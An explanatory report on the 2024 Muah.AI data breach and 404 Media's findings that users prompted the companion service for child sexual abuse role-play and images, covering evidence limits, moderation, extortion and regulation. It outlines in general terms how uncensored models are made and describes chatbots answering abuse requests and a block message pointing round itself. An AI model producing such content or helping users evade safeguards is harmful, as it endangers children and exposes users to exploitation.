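# The Muah.AI data breach and 404 Media's report on its child abuse prompts

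## Muah.AI, the hack and what 404 Media reported

Muah.AI is a website where adults create and talk to AI companions, chatbots that play a lasting character, often a romantic or sexual partner. In September 2024 a hacker stole a database from the site containing text that users had written to its AI systems, along with their email addresses. Joseph Cox revealed the theft on 8 October 2024 in 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*. The data showed that many users had tried to make the chatbots act out the sexual abuse of children.

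Cox and three other journalists from Motherboard, Vice's technology section, launched the technology news site 404 Media in August 2023, according to Outpost's *Journalists doing it for themselves, pt 404* (2023). The founders own, write and edit the site, and they said in its opening announcement that they aimed to build a reader-supported business.

The stolen text consisted of prompts, which users write to tell an AI system what to say, what character to play or what image to make. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images or videos of children, though some countries' laws also cover text. AI-generated CSAM is such material made or altered with AI, whether or not it shows an identifiable child. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a paper on the harms involved, uses the term for both wholly and partly synthetic material. A prompt can ask for CSAM without any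 image being made, and the Muah.AI story is mainly about such requests.

### What Muah.AI sold

Sexual and romantic chatbots are older than the current generation of AI. Fortune traces them back to Replika, a companion app whose users have chatted and flirted with its characters since 2016, and says newer AI tools later helped set off a rush of competitors. Muah.AI is one of these later apps. eSafety's *Muah.AI*, a guide entry by Australia's online safety regulator, lists uncensored text chat, voice chat, and the exchange and generation of photos with a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend. Linklaters' *The muah.ai data breach*, a law firm's briefing, quotes the site as also advertising "virtual therapists".

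According to eSafety's March 2025 entry, Harvard Han founded Muah.AI, which operates from Los Angeles. The minimum age is 18. Muah.AI was not in Apple's or Google's app store, so the stores' rules on parental restrictions did not apply to it.

Muah.AI set itself apart by promising not to interfere with how customers used it. *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024), an account of the breach by the security company Malwarebytes, reproduces the site's statement that each adult should decide how to use AI and that the company therefore did not "actively censor or filter AI". The site's rules did, however, ban underage content. The company also promised customers "absolute privacy" and encrypted communication.

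*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored language models and the services that run on them, gives the most detailed description of the business. Basic use of Muah.AI was free, and paid membership came in three tiers, from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Members could hold live voice calls with their characters, and the more expensive tiers gave access to more powerful models from large AI companies. One of those models came out in January 2025, so the study describes the site some months after the hack, and some details may have been different in September 2024.

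Muah.AI also ran a community on Discord, a group-chat platform, and Lin and colleagues learned much of what they know about the site by reading the messages there. Discord's statistics showed that the community had more than 14,000 active users. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners mentioned paying for membership at some point since September 2023. They treat this as a lower bound, since most customers have no reason to announce a purchase. Neither figure covers the site's whole audience. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their email address appears in a known breach, lists 1.9 million exposed addresses in its entry *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024). An exposed address suggests that somebody once signed up, but doesn't show whether they stayed or paid.

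The business survived the breach. In September 2026 the *Muah AI* page on AI Agent Store, a product directory, listed a free tier and three paid tiers at $69.99, $499 and $999 a year. The cheapest paid tier works out to less than six dollars a month.

### How such a site is put together

A companion site needs few original parts. It runs on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model has no lasting character of its own, so the site stores a written description of one and sends it to the model with each new message, along with some of the earlier conversation. The site then shows the model's answer as the character's next line. AI Agent Store lists appearance, personality, texting style, scenario and remembered context as things Muah.AI customers can adjust, which gives an idea of what such a description contains. An image generator and speech software supply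 the photos and the voice. Free versions of all these components exist. The developer adds user accounts, a way to pay and a database.

The database is the part of the service that matters most for the 2024 breach. A companion can remember its user only if a server keeps what the user has written, and a service with accounts and subscriptions will normally store this alongside something that identifies the customer. Encryption between a user's browser and the server protects messages only in transit, so anyone who gets into the server may still be able to read what is stored there.

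Most large AI companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, including those for sexual content involving children. An uncensored model is a language model trained or altered to rarely refuse. Lin and colleagues describe the main ways developers make one: they train a model on examples with the refusals removed, train it on harmful material, or change its internal workings so that it loses the tendency to refuse.

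Such models are easy to find. Lin and colleagues examined 17,104 language models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and identified 11,598 as uncensored using records of which models they derived from and what data they were trained on. They tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored. About three quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies of other uncensored models, so there are fewer distinct models than the total suggests. Still, a developer who wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse requests can use an existing model instead of building one. The researchers also confirmed that 52 web services ran on uncensored models, and 37 of these services offered sexual role-play.

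Muah.AI was among them. From users' discussions on Discord, Lin and colleagues identified two of the site's chat models as freely available uncensored models that the company had renamed with little more than version numbers. They take the renaming as an attempt to hide the models' origin from customers. That may be right, but a company that expects to replace its models every few months might also choose plain version numbers.

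*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, shows how little labour a companion platform can take. Its reporters interviewed four developers of small platforms. One of them, Noé Campo, built a site called Seewa AI alone in three weeks. When the reporters spoke to him, it had nearly 400 users and brought in roughly $100 a month. Another, Minh Luong, ran a platform called OpenCharacter by himself until he sold it, and puts its users at 100,000. Luong let customers connect models they chose themselves, including open ones without safeguards. Both men could read their users' conversations. Seewa AI falsely told its users that all conversations were encrypted, and Campo remarked to the reporters on how readily people trusted websites with sensitive material.

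There is enough demand to reward such efforts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that put visits from the United Kingdom alone at between 46 and 91 million a month. This makes the hacker's description of the site much easier to believe, though none of it is evidence about Muah.AI itself, including its staff and costs.

### The hacker's account

Almost everything known about the start of the hack comes from the hacker, whom 404 Media quoted anonymously. The hacker said they went to Muah.AI looking for sexual content involving adults and noticed that the site seemed poorly made, like "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together". They began to look around, mostly out of curiosity at first, and said they found weaknesses "relatively quickly". They decided to contact a reporter after seeing what was in the database.

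Nobody else has confirmed the hacker's account of an innocent errand, curiosity and a change of heart, and someone who has broken into a website has good reason to say it began innocently and ended as a public service. Kotaku's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* relayed the hacker's statement to 404 Media that they had no job in the AI industry, which is also unconfirmed. The question arose because the site's administrator accused competitors of financing the attack. 404 Media asked for evidence of this and got none.

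Other parts of the account have outside support. Lin and colleagues based their finding about the models on users' posts, independently of the hacker, and it fits the remark about open-source parts. The theft proves that at least one serious weakness existed, but not how long it took to find.

Have I Been Pwned dates the breach to September 2024 but doesn't give a day. The administrator told 404 Media that the site had detected the hack in the week before the article appeared, around the beginning of October. The intrusion therefore went unnoticed for anywhere from about a day to several weeks. 404 Media published Cox's article on 8 October, and Have I Been Pwned added the breach the same day.

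### What Cox saw and how he checked it

404 Media viewed the data itself rather than relying on the hacker's description, and reported that in many instances users were trying to create chatbots that would role-play child sexual abuse. Kotaku relayed that some of the prompts concerned very young children. The database linked the prompts to email addresses, many of which looked like personal accounts containing the user's real name.

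Troy Hunt, the security researcher who runs Have I Been Pwned, also went through the data and described an enormous volume of requests for CSAM in *Weekly Update 421*. Cox wrote mainly about chatbots and role-play, while Have I Been Pwned describes the stolen prompts as instructions for making images. Muah.AI sold both chatbots and image generation, so "prompt" in the coverage may refer to either. Cox did not establish what Muah.AI produced in response to either kind of prompt, and according to Kotaku, neither 404 Media nor the hacker could confirm that it had generated what these users asked for.

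Cox asked the site's administrator about this, who acknowledged the hack and said the company had moderators who deleted child-related chatbots. The acknowledgement makes it unlikely that the hacker fabricated everything, though it does not confirm that all the data is authentic.

Malwarebytes reported that 404 Media also tried to contact dozens of people whose details were in the database, including users who had written prompts about sex with minors. None of them answered. The link between person and text would have been firmer if a few had confirmed that they held accounts and had written the prompts stored under their addresses, but their silence is weak evidence either way. Those who had written prompts about sex with minors would have been admitting to something that might lead to prosecution in some countries, and the others had their own reasons to keep quiet about using the site.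 Linklaters reported that Muah.AI asked new users to verify their email address, which supports the link indirectly because it makes it harder to open an account with someone else's address.

An unusual number of readers wrote to Cox about the breach. In 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that week, he explained that most articles about data breaches bring in few emails, except when the breach involves sex or adultery. This time, people asked him for the stolen data or asked him to look up particular people in it. One reader claimed that a boyfriend's details were in the database and wanted to know what he had been using the site for.

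## What the stolen prompts prove and whom the leak exposed

The 1.9 million email addresses in Have I Been Pwned's entry are the broadest measure of the breach. The entry also lists AI prompts and sexual fetishes as exposed, but no passwords or payment details, so the danger to users came mainly from what they had written.

Have I Been Pwned normally lets anyone type in an email address and see which breaches include it. It restricts searches of breaches it classes as sensitive, where simply appearing in the data could harm someone. Muah.AI is one of more than 70 such breaches, as is the 2015 hack of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. To search them, people must show that they control the address by following a link in an email. According to Have I Been Pwned's *FAQs*, the service stores only the address and the names of the breaches it appeared in, so a search can't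 reveal what somebody wrote. But people who control a web domain can search for all the addresses on it, so an employer could learn that a member of staff had signed up with a work address.

### Counting addresses, prompts and people

The number of leaked addresses is larger than the number of people who seriously used the site, partly because a company may keep a record for years after someone's only visit. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Ashley Madison Investigation* found that Ashley Madison kept inactive profiles indefinitely in case their owners came back, even though 99.9% of those who did return came back within 29 days. If Muah.AI did the same, many of the 1.9 million addresses belonged to people who had left long before the hack.

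Some addresses in a stolen database may belong to nobody. *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt* (Hunt, 2026) describes checking data stolen from an American clothing company. A first count gave 24.9 million addresses. Hunt then removed computer-generated test records, duplicate staff mailboxes and deactivated accounts, which left 12.9 million. Nothing suggests that the Muah.AI figure is inflated this much, but it is safer to treat it as a maximum.

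The number of these people who asked for sexual content involving children is harder to establish. The best-known figures come from Hunt's text searches of the data, which The Atlantic reported in *The Age of AI Child Abuse Is Here* in October 2024. A search for a phrase giving someone's age as thirteen returned more than 30,000 results, many next to descriptions of sexual acts. A search for a word meaning a prepubescent child returned 26,000. The two figures can't be added because one prompt may contain both terms. Hunt estimated that the data held tens of thousands of prompts for CSAM, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Muah.AI disputed the scale.

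Hunt's searches establish that the phrases occur in the data, but that alone doesn't show that a user asked for abuse content, that the system produced it, or that a particular named person asked for it. A match might not be a request, since a user might mention a child's age in an innocent context. Many image generators also let users list things to leave out, and a cautious user might put words for children on that list. But two searches will miss requests that use other words or other languages, so the number of matches could be lower or higher than the number of requests.

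Still, there is good evidence that many users asked for abuse content. 404 Media and Hunt each looked at the prompts and came to the same conclusion, and the text of a prompt is enough to prove what was requested. The searches don't show how many people made the requests.

The number of matches in a text search doesn't show how many users wrote the prompts. For example, a hypothetical companion site might resend a character's description to the language model with every message and store the full text each time. If 100 users each gave a character a child's age and then sent 300 messages, a search would find 30,000 matches. It would also find 30,000 if 30,000 users each wrote one such prompt and never came back. The 100 users would be about one in 19,000 of the exposed addresses, while the 30,000 would be one in 63. The share also depends on how many addresses belong to real users. If only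 a tenth belonged to people who ever wrote a prompt, 30,000 users would be nearly one in six.

Someone with lawful access to the data could settle much of this by counting the separate accounts behind the matches and reading a random sample of the matches. Without that information, Muah.AI's objection to the scale is hard to judge. The objection is also limited, because even the lowest plausible number of users would have made many requests for content that the site's own rules banned.

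### Requests and outputs

The evidence is much weaker on what Muah.AI produced. According to Kotaku, neither 404 Media nor the hacker could confirm what it generated. Hunt made the same distinction in a blog post that week, writing of abuse material throughout the system and then adding "or at least requests for the AI to generate images of it".

The guide entry from eSafety, the Australian regulator, says the leaked chat histories "indicate it was being used to create" CSAM. For images, this claim goes further than the public evidence. Have I Been Pwned lists prompts but no pictures among the exposed data, and a prompt can fail if the software blocks it, misreads it or breaks down.

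The regulator's wording is easier to defend for chat. Lin and colleagues identified uncensored models on the site, so some users probably received the replies they wanted, but this evidence is indirect because the study came after the hack. In a role-play, the user also writes part of the scene. A long prompt may already contain a sexual story about a child before the chatbot answers, in which case there is little difference between asking for such text and creating it. An image request is different because the picture doesn't exist until the system makes it.

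Official statistics in the United States separate attempts from results. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing text prompts, and more than 7,000 of users who generated or possessed it. More than 133,000 other reports indicated some connection with AI but had too little information to show how it was used. These figures show how often investigators face the same gap in the evidence, but they can't be used to estimate how often a request on Muah.AI succeeded, because they count reports and mostly depend on what companies notice and choose to pass on.

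A British case from 2025 produced stronger evidence than anyone has published about Muah.AI. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, received reports from the public about a chatbot website. Its analysts found a hidden section with illegal AI-generated images, according to IWF's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website*. They recorded 17 reports of such material there between June and early August. The image files also contained the text prompts used to make them, so the analysts could see both the request and its result.

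### From an address to a person

The email addresses in the stolen database link prompts to accounts. Identifying the person behind an account takes another step, even when the address seems to contain a real name, and misidentifying someone could ruin their life.

People often tell Hunt that they have turned up in a breach of a site they never joined. In a blog post answering them, Hunt says that they often did join and have forgotten. But companies also sell personal data, change their names and buy one another, and people sign up with addresses that aren't theirs. Hunt once received a warning from Have I Been Pwned about 000webhost, a web hosting company. Hunt reset the account's password and found that the account was used to manage a stranger's website. The stranger had apparently mistyped an address when signing up. The data stolen from Ashley Madison contained many entries under the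 name Barack Obama.

Sales and takeovers probably explain few of the Muah.AI addresses, since the site was young. Typing errors, jokes and malice are more relevant. The Canadian privacy commissioner criticised Ashley Madison for collecting addresses without verifying them, because anyone could create a damaging profile in somebody else's name. Muah.AI did ask new users to verify their addresses, according to Linklaters. If it enforced this before letting anyone write prompts, then the prompts under an address came from an account that someone with access to the mailbox had approved. The site may still have stored addresses that no one confirmed. Even a verified account doesn't show who wrote the prompts, because people share computers and passwords get stolen.

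Most of the addresses with prompts attached probably lead to the people who wrote them. That is enough to support a statement about users as a group, and it might give police a reason to look for payment records or examine a device, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone. If 99 of every 100 addresses in the database belonged to the person who had used them, a rate invented for illustration, 19,000 addresses would still belong to someone else.

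### Extortion and requests to look people up

Within days, on 11 October 2024, Malwarebytes updated its article to say that people were reportedly using the information in active extortion attempts. There is little public evidence for this, and Deccan Herald attributed the claim to a single social media account. The claim is still plausible, because an extortionist needs little more than a list of addresses and a threatening email.

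Malwarebytes could not say whether the attempts drew on what people had done on the site or only on the leaked addresses. A blackmailer who has the prompts can quote them to the person who wrote them. One who has only the addresses is bluffing, but can send the same threat to everyone on the list, including people who asked for nothing illegal and people who never signed up. Many of them would have reason to be afraid, because a prompt about adults can reveal an affair or a sexual orientation kept secret from family. In the Ashley Madison findings, the Canadian commissioner warned that damage to a person's reputation is difficult to repair and can affect their work, relationships and safety for a long time.

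Readers who asked Cox to look people up presented a more sympathetic case. According to 404 Media, the one who wrote about a boyfriend only wanted to confirm whether he had used the site for "nefarious purposes", and didn't want the whole file or anyone else's entries. A person who shares a home with children could have a serious reason to ask, but the answer would be unreliable. The boyfriend might have used another email address, so finding nothing could be falsely reassuring, and any prompts under the known address might be someone else's. A journalist also has no good way to tell a worried partner from a controlling one.

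The public had a strong interest in knowing what the data showed. Muah.AI banned underage content while advertising that it did not actively censor its AI. Parents, regulators and payment companies had reason to want to know how customers used the service in private, but outsiders had little way of finding out. Whether the requests were crimes depends on the country and the content, but reporting them was in the public interest either way.

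This interest justified describing the prompts in general terms, as 404 Media did, but did not require releasing anyone's name. The hacker took everyone's records to expose the conduct of some, and users who had asked only for adult content had written under the site's promise of "absolute privacy". Publishing the data would have added little to what the public learned from Cox and Hunt, and it would have given blackmailers access to every user's fantasies. Fear of exposure may deter some people from seeking abuse content, and Hunt wrote that anyone in the breach who had created it should be very nervous. But a leak spreads that fear to everyone in the database, whereas a police investigation can target those whose requests give grounds for suspicion.

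### The leaks that followed

Other AI services have since exposed their users similarly. In April 2026, a breach of MyLovely.AI, another AI girlfriend platform, exposed about 106,000 email addresses. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026) lists user-written prompts, links to the resulting images and a small number of Discord and X usernames among the exposed data. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* reported that someone had posted the database on a dark web forum. The database contained 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of them tied to user IDs. Malwarebytes told users to expect blackmail and attempts to publish their identities.

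These figures help distinguish the number of addresses from the number of active users. Even if each of the 70,000 linked prompts came from a different person, about 36,000 of the addresses would have no prompt tied to them. The real number is probably higher, since some users will have written several prompts.

Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* describes a similar leak from another site that generates adult images. The leak exposed 144,000 addresses, along with prompts and links to the generated content. The links are the main difference from Muah.AI. With a prompt and a working link to its result, an investigator can check what the system made instead of guessing from the request. A blackmailer can do the same, which makes the leak worse for ordinary users. The data also included a stated preference for female or trans characters, which could be enough to expose someone who had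 never asked for anything illegal.

The problem extends beyond sexual services to KomikoAI, a platform for making comics, which exposed a million addresses. Have I Been Pwned's *KomikoAI Data Breach* warns that the data lets anyone match individual prompts to specific addresses. Like Muah.AI, these companies stored prompts in a form that could be traced to the users who wrote them. The accounts of the MyLovely.AI, Cuties AI and KomikoAI breaches do not describe requests involving children.

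UpGuard, a security company, found such requests in a 2025 study of role-play chatbots that were leaking their users' messages. Neowin's *AI fantasy chatbots leak explicit user data, including child sexual abuse messages* concludes from the study that people use generative AI for abusive content when they think nobody can see them. The leaked messages are good evidence that some people do, and that it happened on services other than Muah.AI. They are weak evidence of how common it is, because chatbots that leak are not a representative sample of chatbots. Adam Dodge of Endtab, an organisation that works against abuse, was also concerned about the other people whose conversations such services hold, and warned of an "Everest of privacy violations".

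## The company's response and the limits of its moderation

Harvard Han, Muah.AI's founder and administrator, spoke for the company after the breach. Han claimed, without evidence, that competitors had financed the hack. Whether they did matters little for judging the data, because it would not change what users wrote in their prompts.

Han also defended the site's moderation. According to Kotaku, Han said that a team of moderators would "suspend and delete ALL child-related chatbots" on the site's card gallery, Discord, Reddit and elsewhere. The card gallery is a public list of chatbot characters made by users.

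An exchange on the site's Discord server is hard to reconcile with this. Malwarebytes relayed 404 Media's account that, after two people posted there about a reportedly underage character, a moderator told them not to "post that shit" on the server and to "DM each other or something". One exchange can't show how the moderators usually behaved, and this moderator may have been a volunteer. But the moderator objected only to where the users were talking, and sent them to private messages, where no moderator would see the conversation.

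The site's ban on underage content was also hard to reconcile with its promise not to filter. A company can keep to both if it acts only on complaints. According to eSafety's guide entry, Muah.AI's terms of service explained how to report a violation by email and how the company would review the complaint. Complaints can work for a public gallery, where any visitor may come across a forbidden character, but they are nearly useless for a private chat, which is seen only by the user who asked for the content.

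### Where a service can act

A companion service can act on the model, the prompt, the output, the public gallery and the user's account.

Before launch, a developer can choose a model that refuses sexual requests involving children, or train one further until it does. Cleaning the training data also helps, but it is not enough. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a review of four companion services, warns that a model trained on harmless pictures of children and on adult pornography may still be able to generate abuse material. Muah.AI gave up much of the protection that refusals offer when it chose uncensored models.

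A service can also inspect each prompt before the model receives it. The crudest tool is a list of banned words, which misses requests phrased differently and blocks innocent messages, such as a parent's remark about a child's bedtime. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, can consider more of the context. For uploaded pictures, many companies use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of confirmed abuse images. This works only for images already found and catalogued, so it does little against newly generated ones.

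Output checks catch material that prompt checks miss. They matter most for images, where a harmless-looking request can produce an illegal picture. They would also give a company evidence of what its system had made, which the public lacks for Muah.AI.

Lin and colleagues point to ready-made programs, some of them free, that screen what goes into a language model and what comes out. Developers can use these programs even with an uncensored model. Even a one-person site can do some screening. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI alone, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that a moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible CSAM. The single flag could mean that few users ask for such content or that the tool misses most of it.

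A company can also have staff review characters before or after users publish them in a gallery. It can warn or ban users who ask for child abuse content, and report them to the police or to NCMEC, the American centre that receives such reports.

Han's statement to 404 Media concerned public characters. Deleting them stops the site from advertising abuse scenarios and keeps other users from finding them. But a user can still write a similar description for a private character, or start with a harmless public character and steer the conversation toward abuse. An image request may need no character at all. A moderator who looked only at the gallery would have seen little of what the hacker took.

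### Removals from the gallery and users' objections

Later research partly supports Han's account. Lin and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Muah.AI enforced upload rules against role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse and had begun to remove such prompts, although Han had described their removal in 2024 as already routine and complete. The researchers also found that some creators kept trying to evade the rules, and that characters hinting at the banned content still appeared. These findings concern material that users uploaded for others, so they don't show whether the company had become stricter about private conversations.

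In October 2024, soon after the breach, Troy Hunt, who had examined the stolen data, wrote in the notes to the video *Weekly Update 422* that Muah.AI and its users were still pushing back against controls on child abuse requests, and that users got upset when the company talked about introducing them. Hunt gave this only a single line and didn't say how many users objected or why. Some may have wanted the forbidden content, while others may have feared that a clumsy filter would ban them for something legal.

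Users of similar services have made the second complaint. Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* quotes a 19-year-old user of Janitor AI, a companion site that customers could connect to OpenAI's models. The user accepted that OpenAI should keep sexual content from minors but thought it unfair to ban paying adults. That is an objection to limits on adult content, which a filter aimed at child abuse need not block if it is accurate enough.

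Companies that ignore such complaints risk losing users to competitors. The founder of Chub AI, who goes by Lore, told Fortune that restrictions at Character.AI, a much larger companion service, had prompted the creation of a less restrictive rival. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that when Character.AI later stopped teenagers from chatting with its bots, smaller developers tried to recruit them. Even a narrow filter at Muah.AI would have weakened its promise not to interfere and given some customers a reason to leave.

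### How similar services compare

Australia's eSafety Commissioner gathered the best evidence on whether Muah.AI was unusual. On 16 October 2025, the regulator sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking how they had protected children between July and September that year. The questions covered child sexual exploitation and abuse material, which in Australia includes text and AI-generated content.

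The table shows some of the answers that eSafety published in 2026. The percentages show what share of the AI models each company used had no check for new abuse material, meaning material that nobody has yet confirmed and catalogued.

| Service | Trust and safety staff | Models with no check on prompts | Models with no check on outputs | Confirmed user reports of abuse material in three months |
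|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 0% | 0% | 1,527 |
| Chai | 6.5 | 22% | 11% | 8 |
| Chub AI | 0 | 44% | 89% | 47 |
| Nomi | 0 | 33% | 50% | 2 |

The percentages are shares of models, not conversations, so one unchecked model could carry most of a service's traffic. Some models, such as those that only turn text into speech, didn't need every check, and eSafety left them out of the unchecked share. The remaining 11% of Chub AI's models didn't need output checks, which means the company checked no outputs at all. Instead, it chose models it thought less likely to produce adult content. Its only tool against new abuse material in prompts was a list of banned words and phrases.

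A low number of reports is poor evidence that a service has little abuse material, because reports depend on somebody seeing the content. Character.AI is far larger than the other services, which explains part of the gap in their numbers. Nomi, which doesn't let users share their characters, confirmed two reports in three months. All 47 reports that Chub AI confirmed came from trusted flaggers, who are people or organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content, and all concerned drawings. Muah.AI's complaints procedure would also have depended on somebody seeing the material.

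The companies also differed in what they did after detecting a request. Chai switched to a model that refused and condemned the content. Nomi told users to stop and gave seven-day suspensions to those who kept trying, which eSafety considered inadequate for unlawful material. Neither company warned users that they might be committing a crime or said that it reported abuse material to the authorities. Character.AI, which had the most staff, banned or suspended users when abuse material appeared in a chatbot's output, but not when it was only in a prompt. Under that policy, many of the requests in the Muah.AI data would not have led to a ban or suspension.

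Chub AI's conduct in Australia resembled the Discord moderator's advice. Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions there from July 2025, but users who searched for some of them got a message that also suggested a way around the block. It later withdrew from the country.

The companies supplied these answers themselves, and eSafety did not test them. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has since argued that company policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work, and she wants regulators to be able to examine the systems directly. Han's claim calls for the same caution, because no outsider has been able to check it against Muah.AI's records. Still, companies have little reason to exaggerate their failings to a regulator, so their admissions deserve more trust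 than their claims of success. These admissions indicate that weak moderation was common among small companion services a year after the Muah.AI hack.

### Private chat and monitoring

One argument for leaving private chats unmoderated is that adults tell AI companions about desires, affairs and illnesses that they hide from everyone they know, and many would stop if they thought a moderator might read them. Nearly all of these users have done nothing wrong. Stored records can also leak, as Muah.AI's did.

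Users' chat records can also pass legally to another company. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Character.AI had gone bankrupt by October 2026. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring the histories without asking users again.

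The case for monitoring is that an unsupervised site may encourage harmful behaviour. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* draws on Lawless Space Theory, which holds that people are more likely to engage in sexually harmful behaviour online where they feel anonymous and expect few consequences. Muah.AI's promises of privacy and no filtering match that description. The theory doesn't quantify the effect, and some of the site's users would have sought such content anywhere. But users wrote most freely in private chats, and a company that never looks at those chats can't enforce its own ban.

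Privacy and moderation conflict less than they seem to, because some forms of monitoring are much less intrusive than others. When a model runs on a company's server, the server must process the user's words in readable form to produce an answer. Software can check the prompt at that moment, refuse it if necessary and keep no record of the check. Muah.AI instead kept users' prompts while advertising that it didn't actively filter them.

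Bans and reports to the police are more intrusive than refusing a message, since they require a record and usually a person to read it. They also do more damage when the software is wrong. Suppose that users send a million messages, of which 100 ask for abuse content, and that a classifier catches 95 of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent messages, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the company only refused the flagged messages, most users would rephrase them. But banning or reporting everyone flagged would harm thousands of innocent people and overwhelm investigators with useless reports.

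These figures are invented, but a company needs the real ones to decide how severely to act on a flag. Chub AI told eSafety that it didn't know the error rate of any of its tools, and Nomi had stopped recording the rates for some of its tools. Without those rates, neither company could tell how many innocent users its tools had flagged.

Refusals alone are also weak, because a determined user can try again. A reasonable compromise would be to check every prompt and output automatically, keep records only of repeated or serious attempts, and have trained staff read those records before anyone bans or reports a user. Warnings can be a step between a refusal and a ban. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool, practical resources for developers, and measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.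 Such a warning can reach someone before they do anything worse, without staff having to read their prompts.

### Legal duties and enforcement

Australia has the most specific rules for companion services. Its Unlawful Material Standards require these services to report catalogued and new abuse material. Since 9 March 2026, its Age-Restricted Material Codes have required companion chatbots to either prevent sexually explicit content or use suitable age checks to keep children away from it. Companies that break the rules risk civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety.

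Age checks protect children who might use a chatbot, but an adult who asks one for sexual content involving a child would pass them. The duties on unlawful material fit the Muah.AI case better. Because they cover text, a company can't meet them by moderating only its pictures.

Parliament added to these duties on 25 November 2026, when it passed a Digital Duty of Care law, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). While considering the bill, the lower house voted to require services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reported. The first powers to take effect let the commissioner block services that mainly generate fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's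 *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Those powers might not cover a companion site that also makes pictures.

In the United States, where Muah.AI operates, companies must report CSAM to NCMEC as soon as they find it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. A service that inspects none of its outputs may never have anything to report, so the duty gives careless companies little reason to look. California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, regulates companion chatbots, but it focuses on suicide prevention and on users who are minors.

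American states are also suing companies over their AI products. Kentucky's attorney general is suing Character.AI over child safety, Horwitz (2026) reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, alleging that its Grok model generated CSAM and that the company misled consumers about its safety, according to OECD's *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok AI* (2026). The consumer claim could matter for smaller sites, because a company that advertises a ban on underage content may have to show that it enforces the ban. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

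The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, places its main duties on search engines, pornography providers and services where users share content with each other. A public gallery of characters fits the last group more easily than a private chatbot conversation, so the law, much like Muah.AI's moderation, had a gap around private chats. An expert told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that small companion platforms were "slipping through the cracks".

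No regulator is publicly known to have acted against Muah.AI. The site's entry in eSafety's guide is advice for users and carries no penalty. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* did not name Muah.AI in November 2026, though four of its seven entries withheld the name of the service on public safety grounds. One, from May 2026, concerned a site for making fake nude images, as eSafety (2026) announced at the time. Another, from September 2025, concerned a failure to disrupt and deter child sexual exploitation material. That failure resembles the problem at Muah.AI, but the description could fit many other services, and nothing public connects the entry to Muah.AI.

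## Whether requests without a real child are harmful or criminal

After the breach, some people defended the users. Hunt described tweets that excused the requests because there had been no "actual" abuse. He also described a comparison of the requests to "merely thoughts in someone's head". Spelled out, the argument is that nobody abused a child and that typing a prompt in private is close to thinking. The state should not punish people for their thoughts, the argument goes, so it should leave these users alone.

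Most people would agree that the state should not punish thoughts. Whether the rest of the argument works depends on what a user typed, because "prompt" covers very different acts. One user may have written a role-play scene, while another may have asked for a picture of an invented child or a real one. Nobody has established what Muah.AI generated, so some image requests may have produced nothing.

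### Whether a child is harmed

A written role-play about an invented child involves no real child, so the defence is right that nobody abused one. That defence is much weaker when a request involves a real child. An image generator can put a real child's face into a sexual picture, which can humiliate the child even though nobody touched them, and the harm grows as people share the picture. A written scene can also name a real child, such as a pupil or a relative. If any Muah.AI user named a real child, the hack gave a stranger that child's name.

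Critics of AI-generated pictures of invented children point to how the software learned to make them. California's lawmakers declared in 2024 that AI models had learned from datasets containing thousands of images of known abuse victims, according to *California AB 1831 (Child Pornography Crimes)* (2024), a copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation. PACT, a child-protection group, similarly argues in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* that such an image "is not created in a vacuum".

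This is a good argument against companies that train or distribute such models. It is weaker against a user who doesn't know what a model was trained on. It also may not apply to every model, since eSafety has warned that some may not need abuse images in their training data. Coverage of the breach did not establish what Muah.AI's image generator was trained on.

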